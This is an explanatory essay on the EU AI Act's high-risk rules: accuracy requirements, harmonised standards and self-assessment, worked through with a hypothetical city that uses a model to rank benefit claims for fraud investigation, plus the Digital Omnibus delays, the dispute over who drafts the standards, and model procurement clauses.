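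The Act calls that company the provider and the organisation that uses the system the deployer. Its annexes define which systems are high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act would probably not cover MiDAS and Robodebt, which the American definitions would also exclude.

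### How "appropriate" becomes a number

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and unexpected inputs. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them to an "acceptable" level. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The provider chooses both, but the requirement is still stricter than OMB's rules for American agencies, which don't require an agency to set a threshold.

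Article 10 requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to declare the system's accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the deployer to follow those instructions and to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the regulator.

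Technical standards are meant to turn legal terms such as "appropriate" into requirements that can be tested. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the arrangement in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Standards written at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards.

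When CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity" under Article 40, meaning regulators presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may prove compliance some other way, but few companies will want the extra work and legal risk.

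Since no single error rate could suit both exam marking and border control, a general accuracy standard will more likely describe how to choose metrics, run tests and report results than set a maximum error rate. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A standard could meet both criteria and still let the provider decide how many false accusations are appropriate.

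### Which providers can assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Article 43 lets providers do this themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The provider checks its own documentation and quality management, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. Of the Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Their providers can avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards in full.

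Products under Annex I follow the procedures in their own safety laws, which often involve a notified body. In Europe, a sepsis predictor like Epic's would generally count as a medical device and need outside assessment, whereas a model that selects people for fraud investigations would not need it. According to the Act's preamble, this is because certifiers have little experience with AI outside product safety. That was a fair reason to limit outside assessment in 2024, but it leaves the provider of a benefits model approving its own safety requirements, much as Uber did in Arizona. One difference is that national regulators can later demand the provider's documents and take a faulty system off the market.

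### A city that ranks benefit claims

Suppose a city receives 20,000 benefit claims a year and has enough staff to investigate 400. It buys a machine-learning model that ranks claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent.

Annex III covers systems that help public authorities judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The vendor's model would probably be covered even if it only decides which files an investigator opens. Article 6 exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but never those that profile people, and scoring individual claimants is profiling. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. OMB's test, by contrast, depends on whether the output is a "principal basis" for a decision.

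The table shows who would make the main decisions once the high-risk rules apply.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the Act requires | What nobody has to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The provider, probably using past findings of fraud | Consider what the data are supposed to measure (Article 10) | Whether those findings were correct |
| Tolerable rate of false accusations | The provider | "Appropriate" accuracy, and tests against figures chosen in advance (Articles 9 and 15) | A maximum share of honest people among those investigated |
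| Test data | The provider | Representative data that reflect the setting where the system will operate (Article 10) | A test on this city's own claims |
| Threshold | The city, or the provider's default setting | Follow the provider's instructions (Article 26) | The score that triggers an investigation |
| Human check | The provider designs the controls and the city chooses the staff | Staff who can understand and override the output (Articles 14 and 26) | The time per case, or a test of whether staff notice wrong scores |

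The missing limit on false accusations matters most. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, investigating 400 at random would uncover about four frauds. Suppose that 60 of the 400 claims the model ranks highest are fraudulent. The model then finds 15 times as many frauds as random selection, but 85% of the people the city investigates are honest. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the "relevant" metrics without naming any, so the instructions might contain only the 15-fold improvement.

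Whether an 85% error rate is tolerable depends on how an investigation affects the claimant, which the provider can't know unless the city tells it.

The city has one duty that could fill the gap. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal introduction to the Act, notes that before using a high-risk system, public authorities must assess its effect on fundamental rights. Under Article 27, the city must describe who is affected, how the system could harm them, how staff will oversee it and what the city will do if harm occurs. A careful city would add that it will stop using the model if fewer than one in ten investigations finds fraud, but it can complete the assessment without giving any figure.

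The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, must produce a questionnaire for these assessments. The office could include a question about how many people the deployer expects to investigate wrongly each year. Some cities would guess, but they would at least have to consider the question, and somebody could later compare their estimate with the actual number.

The city must also tell claimants that it uses the system. Article 86 lets a person ask what part the system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and anyone can complain to the national regulator. Each country decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies, so the provider might face a fine for a fault even if the city does not.

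If the city builds the ranking itself from a general-purpose chatbot, Article 25 treats the city as the provider, with all the duties in the table. The chatbot's developer normally has to share documentation and known failures and give the city access for tests, but not if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. That statement is probably a good reason for a city without data scientists to buy a different product.

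### What the Digital Omnibus changed

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties apply. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
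|---|---|
| New Annex III systems, such as the city's model | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | After a significant change in design, or by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The last two rows cover more systems than they seem to. If a vendor has sold one copy of a model in the EU by the relevant date, later copies of the same design also count as already on the market. The city could therefore buy such a model in 2029 and have no high-risk duties until August 2030. Vendors also have a reason to avoid major improvements to an old model, since these would bring all the duties into force at once. Data protection law and the Act's bans on certain uses of AI apply throughout.

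Postponing the duties was defensible, because companies would otherwise have had to interpret "appropriate" with almost no published guidance. The new dates are also fixed, so providers will have to comply even if the standards are late again. Giving public authorities until 2030 is harder to justify, because people claiming housing support can rarely go elsewhere.

The Digital Omnibus made smaller changes too. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized can now use the simpler documentation already open to smaller ones, and AI in machinery will mostly follow machinery law. More usefully for the city, deployers may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. The city could check whether its model sends investigators to honest members of one ethnic group more often than to honest members of others. The regulation explicitly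 does not require this check, but a city that runs it must protect the data and delete them afterwards.

### One finished standard

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026. In October 2025, with most of the work unfinished, the two organisations decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if its public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

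The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims the standard "changes everything", which is somewhat overstated. It covers quality management under Article 17, meaning how a provider governs, controls and documents its work. Documentation is useful because a regulator can't check a test that nobody recorded, but a provider could keep excellent records of a model that mostly flags honest people as wrongdoers. Publication also doesn't give providers the presumption of conformity, which requires the Commission's review and a citation in the Official Journal. There was no sign of that citation by early December.

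Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are among those not yet published. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government list from 2026, counts 18 published documents from the committee responsible and 35 in development. The five published documents it highlights include three technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

The Commission could not simply adopt an existing international standard for quality management. It considered ISO/IEC 42001, which many companies already use, but found that the standard's concept of risk and overall aim differed fundamentally from the Act's. ISO standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people. The American bank guidance has the same weakness, since it defines model risk by the bank's losses.

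### The dispute over who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how CEN and CENELEC were writing the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work, although the standards will affect fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public must have access to them. The group therefore wanted the drafting to be public too, and wanted CEN and CENELEC to disclose meeting minutes, the experts' employers and the clients of any consultants who take part.

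The experts' employers are hard to identify. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who else took part or whom they represent. When the group asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it had no documents containing them.

The Commission denies that industry dominates, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence without the experts' names, because an "independent" may be a consultant to a technology company. A head count also does not show who wrote the text. The complaint's claim of dominance is equally hard to verify without the names.

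The Commission also argues that industry should have a central role, because turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes specialised knowledge and companies are the main users of the result. Other groups also take part. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on quality and risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. EU grants fund part of this participation, including an average of €366,000 a year for the trade unions' work on standards of every kind. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

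The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law. After a citation, the European Parliament or a national government can formally object. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, considered the review meaningful and found no maladministration, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. She had pointed out in an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court has not decided whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

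Defenders of standards make two good general points. Legislators lack the knowledge to write a test for an image classifier, and a committee can revise a standard without a new law. The second point is weaker for AI, because the committee began work in June 2021 and took five years to publish its first standard for the Act. When a standard skips the final vote under the accelerated procedure, the committee leaves comments from the public consultation for the next version. A serious flaw that someone spots in the draft may therefore remain in the published standard, and correcting it later will not help people whom a system has already judged.

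There is a strong case for letting experts decide questions of measurement, such as how large a test sample must be, but not for letting them decide how many honest claimants a city may investigate for each fraud it finds. A standard could therefore require the provider to report that ratio and let an elected council or a public authority set the limit.

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. Common specifications would at least come from an institution that answers to the European Parliament.

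### The EU's model contract clauses

A public buyer can settle some of these questions in its contract. The EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. They build on terms that the city of Amsterdam developed in 2018. A network of public buyers supported by the Commission updated the clauses in March 2025.

The full version turns many of the provider's duties under the Act into promises to the buyer, covering risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A city can enforce these promises itself without waiting for a regulator, and it can make them binding now, even though the Act's own duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. It could also use similar terms for rule-based software that the Act does not cover. The European clauses deal much more directly with how a system performs than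 GSA's clause for American agencies, which is mostly about data.

The clauses still don't specify accuracy levels or metrics. The buyer and supplier have to write these into the contract themselves, and a hurried official could copy them from the vendor's brochure. The clauses also leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a city that adds them to a weak contract may have no acceptance test and no right to withhold payment.

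The city could require a three-month trial of its ranking model, in which investigators check the 100 highest-ranked claims and 100 random ones without knowing which are which. The city would pay the final quarter of the price only if at least 15 of the highest-ranked claims were fraudulent. With a sample this small, a model with a true rate of 15% would fail almost half the time, so the two sides might agree on a pass mark of ten or pay for a longer trial. The random claims would give a rough idea of how much better the model is than chance.

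A large city could probably get a vendor to accept such a term, but a small town might have to join with other towns. The contract would also bind only the city and the vendor, so a claimant whom the city wrongly investigated could not enforce it. The claimant might never learn about its limit unless the city published the figure and the trial results.
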